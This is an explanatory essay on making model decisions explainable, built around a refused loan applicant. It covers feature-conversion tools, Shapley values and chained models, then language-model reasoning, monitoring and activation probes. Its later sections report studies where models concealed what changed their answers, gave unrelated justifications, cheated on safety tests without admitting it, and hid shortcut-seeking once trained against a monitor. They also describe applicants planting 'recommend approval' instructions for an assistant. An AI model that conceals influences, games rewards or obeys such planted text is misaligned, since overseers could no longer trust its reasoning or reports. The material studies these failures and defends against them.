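2. The explanation method runs. Whenever it needs a prediction, Pyreal converts the trial data to the model-ready space, so that "Hill" becomes 0, 1, 0. The method returns −0.40 for income, −0.50 for the risk score and −0.29 for the district.
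3. Pyreal carries the explanation back to the original space by undoing any transformation that made the data harder to read. Standardised income becomes income again. The district can stay, because it is easier to read than a full address.
4. Pyreal carries the explanation on to the interpretable space if that differs from the original. For the house, this could mean adding the contributions of latitude and longitude and labelling the result with the neighbourhood.
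5. Pyreal converts the applicant's own values, so that "$35,000" appears beside −0.40.

The last step applies only to local explanations. A developer who forgets it will show a correct contribution next to a number nobody recognises.

None of this is difficult in theory, but engineers have to write new code whenever they add a transformation or try another explanation method, and they may make a mistake each time. To show how much work Pyreal saves, Zytek and colleagues print the code an engineer would otherwise write for a single explanation. That code deletes the one-hot columns just before trying to add them up, so it would fail if run.

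Pyreal took at most 8.64% longer than hand-written code that did the same conversion. It took up to 87% longer than not converting at all, but that was for a very fast method, and the absolute delay would rarely matter for one applicant.

### Undoing each transformation

The rule for undoing a transformation depends on the type of explanation. Pyreal's rules for contributions differ from its rules for examples, such as counterfactuals:

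| Transformation | Contributions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | Add up the columns' contributions | Turn the columns back into a category |
| Standardising a number | Leave the contribution unchanged | Multiply by the standard deviation and add the average |
| Dropping a feature | Give the dropped feature 0 | Write "any" |
| Grouping numbers into ranges | Give the number its range's contribution | Keep the range and state its limits |
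| Merging categories | Give the category the merged group's contribution | Keep the group and list its members |

Adding up the three district columns gives −0.29, as before. Undoing the standardisation gives the applicant a counterfactual they can use. With the present risk score, the lender would approve the applicant if their income were above $53,750, which is 1.375 standard deviations above average. If the bureau corrected the score to 1, an income above $47,500 would be enough.

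Contributions can be left unchanged after standardising because a smooth, reversible change to a variable's scale does not alter its Shapley value, as long as the model is the same one re-expressed on the new scale. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove this in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. Retraining on rescaled data may produce a different model. The lender still has to convert the weights it shows to an auditor, so the income weight of 0.8 per standard deviation becomes 0.08 per $1,000.

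Amoukou and colleagues also show that the one-hot rule, although widely used, is generally wrong. It works for the loan formula because the formula only adds. Suppose instead that a tree ensemble takes 0.6 off the log-odds when the Harbour column is 1, the Hill column is 0 and the risk score is above average. Anyone with a 1 under Harbour has a 0 under Hill, so the penalty depends on only two facts, the district and the risk score. If the baseline is a Hill resident with an average score, each fact should get −0.3. A method that treats every column as a separate feature gives each of the three conditions −0.2. Adding up the district columns then gives the district −0.4 and leaves the risk score with −0.2.

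In a simulation with one category and three numerical features, Amoukou and colleagues found that the category's summed contribution often had the wrong sign. The contributions of the numerical features changed as well. To fix this, they keep the category's columns together as a single feature throughout the calculation, so the method reveals or hides the whole district at once.

Engineers can get the same result by applying the explanation method to the original features instead of the encoded columns. They define the function to be explained as the encoding followed by the model, so it takes "Harbour" and returns a probability. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses this design to explain trees, ensembles and neural networks in terms of the same features. Patel uses it with census data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). The model received 106 columns,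 but the explanation method worked with only 12 features. Otherwise, occupation alone would have had 15 separate contributions.

This is probably the better choice for a new system, since there is no one-hot encoding to undo. The disadvantage is speed, because some of the fastest methods work directly on a model's internal structure and can't handle an encoding step that comes before it. Patel used a general method that took about 2.5 seconds per explanation, which is fine for one refusal but slow for an audit of 10,000.

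Some transformations have no rule for undoing them. If the lender adds an applicant's salary and rental income before passing the total to the model, the contribution of −0.40 belongs to the total and doesn't show how much came from salary. When a conversion is missing, Pyreal skips it or, if later conversions depend on it, stops there. Developers therefore need to check whether the chart is fully converted.

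Zytek and colleagues also leave for future work a formal check of whether converted explanations stay faithful to the model. Given the problem with one-hot columns, a lender should check this itself for any model that isn't purely additive.

### Ratings from 94 people

Zytek and colleagues recruited 94 people online and asked how useful they found converted explanations. Thirty of them had worked in real estate. Participants also rated their experience with data science, statistics or AI from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as little experience.

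Each participant saw charts of feature contributions for two models, one predicting California house prices and the other predicting whether a student would pass a course. They saw five converted charts for one model and five unconverted charts for the other, and rated the usefulness of each from 1 to 5.

| Group | Converted | Unconverted |
|---|---|---|
| General participants with little data experience (28) | 3.06 | 2.40 |
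| General participants with more data experience (36) | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real estate workers, house prices only (30) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Pyreal is meant for the first group, whose members rated about 40% of the converted explanations as very or extremely useful, compared with about 20% of the unconverted ones. Even so, an average of 3.06 is only the middle of the scale. The difference among real estate workers was small, and people with more data experience gave the unconverted charts higher ratings.

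A second study makes that last result harder to interpret. In it, 20 new participants saw both versions side by side. The 12 with little data experience chose the converted version in 110 of 120 comparisons. The 8 with more experience also chose it in 61 of 80, or 76% (the paper prints 75.25%). Perhaps experienced people don't mind standardised values when those are all they see, but prefer dollars when offered both.

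Both studies measured perceived usefulness, but neither tested whether participants understood the model better or made better decisions. The credit card study by Xuan and colleagues showed how easily people misread accurate charts.

In written comments, 21 of the 23 people in the first group who said what made an unconverted chart less useful reported trouble with the features or their values. One asked what −0.58 bedrooms meant. Converted charts received seven comments that questioned the model's reasoning, such as an objection that income affected the price too much, while unconverted charts received one. This is a good sign, because people probably have to understand a chart before they can object to the model behind it, but there were very few such comments.

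The real estate workers had a different difficulty. They could read the labels but misunderstood what the numbers counted. Each row described a block of houses, but they were used to thinking about single homes, and one could not understand why there were 190 bedrooms. A lender should watch for the same mistake with "card use: 0.5", which an applicant could read as half a dollar, half of their cards or half of their credit limit.

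### Grouping values into ranges

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that grouping ages into ranges such as "30 to 39" can change which reasons come first in an explanation. They used SHAP, a popular software tool for estimating Shapley values. Such ranges are easy to read, and a designer might group ages without considering this effect.

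They give the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant in a dataset where most borrowers are older. Her age is unusual, so it gets a large contribution in the explanation. If the lender describes her as "under 50", she looks like most of the other borrowers, and her age seems to matter less.

Their main demonstration uses a real person from ACS Income, a dataset of 46,144 people in Virginia in 2018. The model, a tree ensemble, predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000. With exact ages, age was the most important feature in the explanation of this person's prediction. The researchers then divided the ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median for its range. Age dropped to fifth in importance, although the model was the same.

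It is unclear how much the contribution changed. The figure's caption gives a weight of 0.99 before grouping and 0.37 after, but the text gives −0.59 for the same "before" chart. The text also calls the move from first to fifth a drop of five positions, when it is four. The caption and text agree on the ranks, so those are safer to quote.

In a wider set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained new models on grouped ages. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places. The dataset has only eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking counts one-hot columns separately, which means part of that figure comes from the encoding.

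They also used ACS Public Coverage, which records whether 25,524 people in the same state and year have public health insurance. In that dataset, merging racial categories brought the importance of race close to zero. Someone could make such choices deliberately to hide a factor from an auditor. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover how data is prepared. An auditor of the lender should therefore ask for the ungrouped records as well as the model.

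Patel tested how large the effect is for typical people by keeping one tree ensemble fixed, grouping ages in six ways and explaining the same 120 people each time. SHAP's estimates depend on random samples, so they vary a little between runs even when nothing else changes. Patel measured that variation first, then found that grouping changed the contribution of age by 2.4 to 59 times that variation, depending on the age ranges. With LIME, the change was larger than the variation between runs for only two of the six groupings.

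The order of the reasons was much more stable than in Hwang and colleagues' example. The typical person kept the same top three features under every grouping. The two results are compatible, because the earlier demonstration showed what can happen to one person, and Patel also kept the one-hot columns out of the ranking. The choice of grouping matters less for a lender that lists its main reasons than for one that tells an applicant exactly how much each reason counted.

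Patel also shows that keeping the model fixed is less reassuring than it sounds. Grouping ages before they reach the model gives exactly the same SHAP result as changing the ages of the person and the comparison group in the same way, then explaining the original model. With three equal ranges, everyone under about 41 was given the age 29.

Suppose the lender using the loan formula replaces every below-average income with $30,000 and every other income with $50,000, and half the population falls on each side. This applicant's $35,000 becomes $30,000. The contribution of income doubles from −0.40 to −0.80, which makes it the main reason for refusal, and the estimate falls from 18% to 13%. This explanation would be correct for someone who earns $30,000, but not for this applicant.

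If the model was trained on exact values, the lender can avoid this by calculating the contributions first and grouping values into ranges only for display. The screen can show "$30,000 to $40,000" beside a contribution calculated from $35,000.

### Passing contributions back through the bureau's model

After all these conversions, the largest reason for the refusal is still "risk score: 2". The applicant can read it but can't tell what they did to get it, because the score is the output of another model. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) introduces a method called G-DeepSHAP for cases where one model's output is another model's input.

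The method starts with the last model and works backwards. It first calculates how much the score contributed to the final output, then divides that amount among the score's own inputs. Their rescale rule does the division in proportion to how far each input moved the score:

contribution of an input = contribution of the score × (change in the score due to that input ÷ total change in the score)

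The method measures all the changes relative to a comparison person, repeats the calculation for many comparison people, and averages the results. For models that only add weighted terms, comparing with a single average person gives the same answer.

Suppose the bureau uses this formula, where card use is the share of their credit limit that a person has borrowed:

r = 0.5 × late payments + 2 × card use

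This applicant has 2 late payments and card use of 0.5, so r = 1 + 1 = 2. The average person has 1 late payment and card use of 0.25, so r = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Each input raised the score by 0.5 out of a total of 1, and each therefore gets half of the score's −0.50:

| Reason | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $35,000 | $40,000 | −0.40 |
| District | Harbour | Mixed | −0.29 |
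| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Card use | 50% of limit | 25% of limit | −0.25 |

The total is still −1.19 because the rule preserves the sum at every step. But income has replaced the bureau score as the largest reason for the refusal, only because the lender split the score's contribution in two.

Either order is defensible, which is awkward for a lender that wants to name one main reason. The lender could move a factor down the list by splitting it into smaller parts, or move several up by combining them. The clearest display would probably show both levels, with the bureau score at −0.50 and its two parts indented beneath it. The applicant could then see that credit history counted most overall and which parts of it to check or change.

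The same rule can fill one of the gaps in Pyreal. Total income is the output of a simple model, salary plus rent, so the lender can split its contribution between salary and rent if it knows both amounts for the applicant and for the comparison group.

For the loan, the split is exact because both formulas are linear. For curved models or tree ensembles, it is an approximation because the rule assumes that each point of change in the score had the same effect on the final output.

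The rule can also miss reasons that cancel out. Someone with 2 late payments and no card debt would have r = 1, the same as the average person. The score would contribute nothing, so the rule would assign 0 to both inputs, even though the late payments counted against this person by 0.25 and the low card use counted in their favour by the same amount. Averaging over many comparison people makes exact ties like this less of a problem.

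### Experiments with G-DeepSHAP

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulation of the lender's situation. They divided the 22 features of a credit dataset among three models. One produced a fraud score, another produced a credit score, and the third, representing the bank, used both scores and its own features to predict whether a customer would be a good risk.

When they explained only the bank's model, the two scores were among the most important reasons. Passing the contributions back showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the customer had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the customer had fallen behind on a payment.

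To check the explanations, the researchers hid the five features that each method ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved. If an explanation is good, hiding those features should move the prediction a lot. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best general methods, which treat the whole series of models as one, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also about ten times faster than LIME, which did much worse. The test is better evidence for the ranking of the features than for the exact size of each contribution.

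The method performed similarly when a neural network processed images of handwritten digits and passed its output to a tree ensemble. It matched the best general method in accuracy and beat two others.

Engineers can also treat the model's error as the last step in the series and find which inputs contributed to it. Chen and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted deaths from health survey data, after changing some recorded weights from kilograms to pounds. The inputs' contributions to the prediction looked much as they had in training, so the fault was easy to miss. Their contributions to the error revealed the fault among people who had died, but not clearly among those who had survived. The lender could use the same approach to look for an income recorded per month instead of per year.

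### When different firms own the models

The general methods in the credit experiment needed access to all three models. A real lender can't run the bureau's model, and the bureau won't want to hand it over. G-DeepSHAP lets each firm do its own part of the calculation:

1. The lender finds that the risk score contributed −0.50 and sends that figure to the bureau.
2. The bureau divides it into −0.25 for late payments and −0.25 for card use, and sends both back.
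3. The lender adds them to its own reasons and shows the applicant the full list.

Neither firm has to show the other its formula, but they have to cooperate and use the same group of people for comparison. If they used different averages, the bureau's split would not fit the lender's figure.

Chen and colleagues built all three models themselves, so their experiment shows that the calculation works but not that competing firms would take part. A bureau might have good reason to refuse, because the lender could work out its formula. The lender knows that its own formula subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds for each point of risk score. If one extra late payment contributes −0.25, the lender can infer that the bureau adds half a point for each late payment. A more complicated model would be harder to reconstruct, but the exact contributions for thousands of applicants could still reveal a lot about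 it. The bureau could send back rounded figures or only a ranking, but the explanation would then be less faithful to the models.

An approximate method may also be the wrong choice for explaining a refusal. Chen and colleagues suggest that G-DeepSHAP may be better suited to finding faults and leads for further study, and that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions. They add that neither alternative is feasible in many cases where separate firms own the models, as in credit scoring, their main example.

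The firms can at least check an important reason without relying on the rescale rule. The bureau reruns its model with one late payment instead of two and gets a score of 1.5. The lender puts that score into its own formula, and the estimate rises from 18% to 22%. Both results are exact, so the applicant learns that removing a wrongly recorded late payment would help but would not be enough to get the loan.

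## Showing a language model's written reasoning and sources

The lender and the bureau could trace part of a refusal to two late payments because both use short formulas. A language model has billions of weights and reads free text, so nobody can explain its answer with a few lines of arithmetic. The model can produce more text about its answer, though, and people may treat that text as an explanation.

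Suppose the lender gives its officers an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the bureau's report, the applicant's bank statements and the officer's notes, then recommends approving the loan, refusing it or asking for more evidence. For this applicant, it recommends refusal. Besides the recommendation, the officer could see the reasoning the model wrote beforehand, a justification it wrote afterward, and links to passages in the file.

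### The order in which the text appears

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, including what the model has already written. A sentence can therefore influence only the text after it.

| Material | When it appears | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Before the answer | Steps that may have shaped the answer |
| Justification | After the answer | Arguments for the answer that a person can check |
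| Source link | During or after the answer, though the model may have read the passage earlier | Where to check a claim |

A model's written reasoning may or may not affect its answer. The officer's notes might include the words "seems unreliable", and those words might be enough to produce a refusal whatever reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model could then write two paragraphs about late payments and never mention the note.

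*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about process (the steps a model took) from questions about influence (why it gave a particular answer). Chain of thought, or CoT, is another name for written reasoning. An officer who wants to know whether the assistant added up three months of income correctly is asking about process, and can redo the sum. Whether the note changed the recommendation is a question about influence, which is harder to answer from the text because the text may leave out the fact that mattered.

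A justification that the model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. It may still be correct, and an officer can check it against the file. But the model generates it from whatever text is available at that point. If the product has already discarded the reasoning, the justification is based only on the file and the recommendation.

### Testing reasoning with planted hints

Researchers can't usually see what determined an answer, so they plant something that they know will change some answers and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models whose weights are public. The questions were 498 multiple-choice items, of which 300 covered general academic subjects and 198 were graduate-level science. The test had four steps:

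1. Each model answered every question without a hint.
2. It answered again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer that Young had picked at random.
3. Young counted the hint as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer.
4. For those cases only, other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Young tested six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs including those without hints. One kind, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely worked, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five were text, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. They changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time.

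Young judged these cases in two ways. The main method used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and used a panel of three models to judge the rest.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, main method | Acknowledged, phrases first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
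| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The row for the professor shows why the method matters. Nearly all of the reasoning in that row mentioned the professor, but only about half relied on the professor's opinion, according to the main method. A model can mention a hint in its reasoning, give an unrelated argument and still reach the hinted answer. A reader would then know that the model had received the hint, but not that the hint had changed the answer.

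The rate also varied widely between models. By the main method, it was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, and model size barely predicted it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, although a 2025 Anthropic study using the same six kinds of hint had put it at 39%. Young suggests that the newer hints may have been more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, or the model may have changed in the meantime. A figure like 70% therefore describes a particular combination of model, hints and judge, and shouldn't be quoted as the reliability of written reasoning in general.

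The study has other weaknesses. Young compared the automatic judges with one another but not with human labels. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each piece of reasoning, but one model's reasoning was typically 3,818 tokens long, probably around 15,000 characters. Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, in which case there was no influence for their reasoning to mention. Still, these problems would have to be very large to overturn the basic finding that hints often changed answers without the reasoning making this clear.

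The lender can run a similar test on its own assistant. It adds the note "I would refuse this one" to each of 200 old files and compares the recommendations with and without the note. If the note turns 40 approvals into refusals and the written reasoning openly relies on it in 28 of them, the assistant disclosed the note's influence in 70% of those cases. The other 12 cases are more useful than the percentage, because they show engineers what the reasoning contains when it omits the real influence.

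Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for the telltale words. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, since the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss the hint. Either way, an officer who sees only the recommendation will miss most of the influences that the reasoning would have revealed.

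### Asking the model why afterwards

A planted hint tests whether an influence shows up in the reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead inserted a sentence into the reasoning itself, checked whether the answer changed, and then asked the model to explain its answer.

Each of the 50 prompts asked for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, and each had one item that models almost always included, such as Einstein. The inserted sentence gave a reason to leave that item out. In the plausible version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. In the extreme version, it was that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. The researchers collected 100 responses per prompt from each of three models under each condition. They then asked the model why the item was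 missing, and counted it as disclosing the influence only if it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Item included: no insertion | Item included: extreme | Item included: plausible | Influence disclosed: extreme | Influence disclosed: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

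The middle columns show that changing the written reasoning changed these models' answers, so the answers depended at least partly on the reasoning.

The last two columns show that the models' justifications usually left out the inserted reason and gave an unrelated, respectable one instead, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. Someone reading only that justification would have no grounds to doubt it.

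Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, which is the total number of responses with an insertion. If they also asked about lists that included the item, those cases could hardly count as disclosure. With the plausible reason, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of 56.4% of lists, so its true disclosure rate could be as high as 63% (35.3 ÷ 56.4). The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason only from 5.1% to 6.9%.

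The inserted sentences were also artificial, and a model might describe its own reasoning more accurately than text that somebody else wrote. But evidence from more realistic tasks supports the same conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests and afterwards asked the models about their actions. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described the behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases. Even when they acknowledged an action, they often presented it as permitted.

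An officer can use a justification as a list of arguments to check. If it cites two late payments and the file contains them, the officer has learned about the applicant's payment history, but not whether the late payments caused the recommendation. To find that out, someone has to remove them from the file and run the assistant again.

### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

The tests above used models that write out much of their work. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps, and they can better control what their reasoning reveals when prompted to. Some of these properties are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI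 Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better initial training on text and some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. Neither ability perfectly predicts how well people can monitor a model, because a model that can leave something out of its written reasoning may not do so. Wang and colleagues still expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable.

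The lender can therefore rely on a good result on the planted-note test only until the supplier updates the model. Reviewers should rerun the test after each update and keep the earlier results for comparison. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a more thorough approach for model developers, which treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. If several indicators raise an alarm at once, the one earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

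### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by training on it. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). A shortcut here means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by writing a program that returns the expected test answers without doing the calculation.

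Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were roughly 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

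This was one small run and not part of a released model. However, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, so the penalty likely caused the change.

The result was also predictable from an earlier OpenAI study. *CoT Monitoring* had found that a second model could catch the first one's shortcuts by reading its reasoning, and often did much better than by looking at actions and outputs alone. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training helped, but with enough of it, models learned to hide their intent in the reasoning, as the blogger thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

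Designers shouldn't reward a model for making its text look acceptable if that text is meant to inform people. Suppose the lender's reviewers mark down any draft whose reasoning mentions Harbour, and the lender uses their marks to train the assistant further. The assistant could learn to leave out the word while the address still affected its recommendation. To target that effect directly, the lender would do better to run each file twice, once with a Harbour address and once with a Hill address, and penalise any difference between the recommendations.

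The same problem can arise without anyone deciding to train on the reasoning. If officers can see the reasoning when they rate the assistant, their ratings will partly reflect how the reasoning reads, and a supplier may later train on those ratings. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists accidental leakage of reasoning into grading among several threats. Another threat is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding only the answer can still change the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning out of the reward reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

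There may be a safe way to reward reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for carrying information about the model's own output, without using a monitor or labels. It was tried on three models whose reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, one of them through training against a monitor, and it improved all three. But text can predict an answer without explaining it. Reasoning that began "this will be a refusal" would let an officer predict the recommendation but not understand the reason for it. The lender should still check any model trained this way with planted notes.

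### Links to source passages

Whether a linked passage supports a claim is a separate question from whether the model used the passage to produce it. For example, the assistant might state that the applicant made two late payments and link to a line in the bureau's report. The officer can read the line to check that it supports the statement. To find out whether the assistant used the line, an engineer can change it to show no late payments, run the assistant again, and see whether the statement changes.

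A source can support a statement even if the model didn't use it, and the model can use a source that contradicts what it writes. Suppose the assistant states that US lenders generally have 30 days to notify an applicant, and links to Regulation B. The regulation supports the statement, but the model may have learned the rule in training and would have written the same sentence without the link. This hardly matters to an officer who only wants to know the rule. Now suppose the bureau's report lists "0 late payments in 2 years" and the assistant misreads this as two late payments. Deleting the line would remove the mistake, so the model did use it, even though it contradicts the claim.

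Some systems retrieve passages and give them to the model before it writes an answer, so the passages can shape the answer. A system could also write the answer first and then search for passages that match it. Links to those passages can show that they support the answer, but not that the model used them to write it. The search is also likely to skip passages that contradict the answer.

The test for use can mislead when sources overlap. If the late payments appear in both the bureau's report and the bank statements, deleting them from only one may not change the answer, and an engineer could wrongly conclude that the model used neither. The engineer should delete them from each source separately, then from both. Changing a fact is often more revealing than deleting it, because the altered value may turn up in the answer.

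A source can be wrong even if it supports the model's claim and the model used it. For example, a credit bureau report that mixes up two people's files will fully support a false claim about an applicant. A link to the report lets the loan officer read the relevant line to the applicant, who may spot the mistake.

Links can also make an answer look better supported than it is. The preference data that Bhalla and colleagues audited rewarded answers on sensitive subjects for including links, and almost all of those links were invented. Software can check that a link leads to a real passage, but checking that the passage supports the sentence is harder to automate, so a person should check a sample.

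All this checking helps only if the officer reads the linked passage, and officers with a queue of applications may not open many links. The lender can record how often they do. To find out whether links help officers catch mistakes, the lender can plant errors in practice files, give half the officers drafts with links and the other half the same drafts without, and compare how many errors each group finds. It should also count how often officers reject correct statements, since an officer who rejects everything will catch every error. Quoting the relevant line beside the claim would save the officer a click and is probably worth trying first.

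### What to show, what to keep and how to label it

The loan officer should see the recommendation, the facts it mentions and the source line for each fact. A short justification can help if the screen presents it as arguments to check. The full reasoning is a poor default for the officer because it can be long and is easy to mistake for a record of what determined the answer. But some influences appear only in the reasoning, so it shouldn't be hidden completely. The lender could have a reviewer or a second model check it for certain problems and send the officer a specific warning, such as "The draft reasoning refers to your own note about this applicant."

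A refused applicant needs the reasons for the actual decision, and a justification generated afterwards can't replace them. A language model can help word those reasons as long as software checks every figure against the original calculation.

Reviewers should have the complete reasoning, the passages that the model received, the prompt, the model's version and the results of any reruns. They may also want to compare the reasoning with the results of probes, which estimate a property from a model's activations. The lender has to save this material when the assistant runs, because asking the model for its reasons a year later would only produce another justification.

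A model's supplier may not provide all of its written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. Anthropic had settings for full text, a summary or nothing, and the default depended on the model. The original text may already omit something that influenced the answer, and a summary written by a model can omit more, so it is a poor substitute for the original in an audit.

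Labels should state when the text appeared and what a reader can conclude from it:

| Material | Who sees it | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Reviewers | "Written before the recommendation. It may leave out things that affected the result." |
| Summary of the reasoning | Reviewers, if the original is unavailable | "An automatic summary. The original may contain more." |
| Justification | Loan officer | "Written after the recommendation. Check these points against the file." |
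| Passage the model received | Loan officer and reviewers | "The assistant had this passage when it wrote the draft. We have not tested whether it changed the result." |
| Passage found later | Loan officer and reviewers | "Found after the assistant wrote the draft, to help you check this statement." |

The lender should use the heading "Why the AI recommended refusal" only where someone has changed the relevant fact, rerun the assistant and seen the recommendation change, even though it would be a more natural heading for most of these.

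## Reading a language model's internal signals

A language model's written reasoning can omit a factor that changed its answer, but the model must compute its activations to write anything. Engineers can read these activations by training a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether a request is harmful.

Applicants might plant instructions for the lender's assistant, for example by writing "recommend approval" in the description of a bank transfer. The assistant might follow the instruction without mentioning it. The lender could train a probe to warn a reviewer about such files.

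### Building a probe

1. Collect labelled examples, say 500 files with a planted instruction and 500 without. Some of the clean files should contain harmless instructions, such as "please pay by Friday", or the probe may simply learn to detect commands.
2. Run each file through the model and save the activations at one layer. Engineers often average them over all the tokens or keep only those at the last token of the prompt.
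3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations.
4. Choose a threshold on separate examples. Scores above it trigger an alert.
5. Decide what the person who receives an alert should do about it.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The x's are activations, the w's are learned weights and b is a constant. The formula has the same form as the loan model's, with activations in place of income and risk score. With activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −1, and b = −0.2, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the score is 0.60. As with the loan estimate, the lender has to check whether a score of 0.60 corresponds to a 60% chance.

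Engineers often choose a layer near the middle of the model, but they can also compare several. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) fitted probes for toxic comments at five layers of GPT-2, a small older model. The probe nearest the input did worst, and the other four scored too closely to rank with 300 test comments.

A flexible probe can also score well by memorising its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internals, recommends fitting the same probe to randomly assigned labels for comparison. If the probe gets 94% right with the real labels and 60% with the random ones, the activations probably carry the property, but if it gets 90% with the random ones, the 94% is only weak evidence that they do.

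### False alerts when the property is rare

Suppose 10 of the lender's next 10,000 files contain a planted instruction. The probe catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean files:

| | Files | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 10 | 9 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 100 |

The probe classified 99% of the files correctly, but 100 of its 109 alerts (about 92%) were false. A probe that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every file it was meant to flag.

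Raising the threshold might cut false alerts to 0.1% of clean files but catch only 7 of the 10 planted instructions. The reviewer would then get 17 alerts, 10 of them false. The better choice depends on how long a check takes and how much damage a missed file can do. If a check takes five minutes, reviewing the alerts from the lower threshold takes about nine hours and finds two more files.

The reviewer needs an instruction more than a score. They can act on "Possible instruction to the assistant in the bank statement. Read the transfer descriptions before using this draft." A score such as "Injection probe: 0.97" looks like near-certainty, even though most alerts may be false.

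### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions. The researchers trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on kinds of request that were rare in the training data or missing from it.

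Each threshold was chosen by weighting the errors. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted much less than either.

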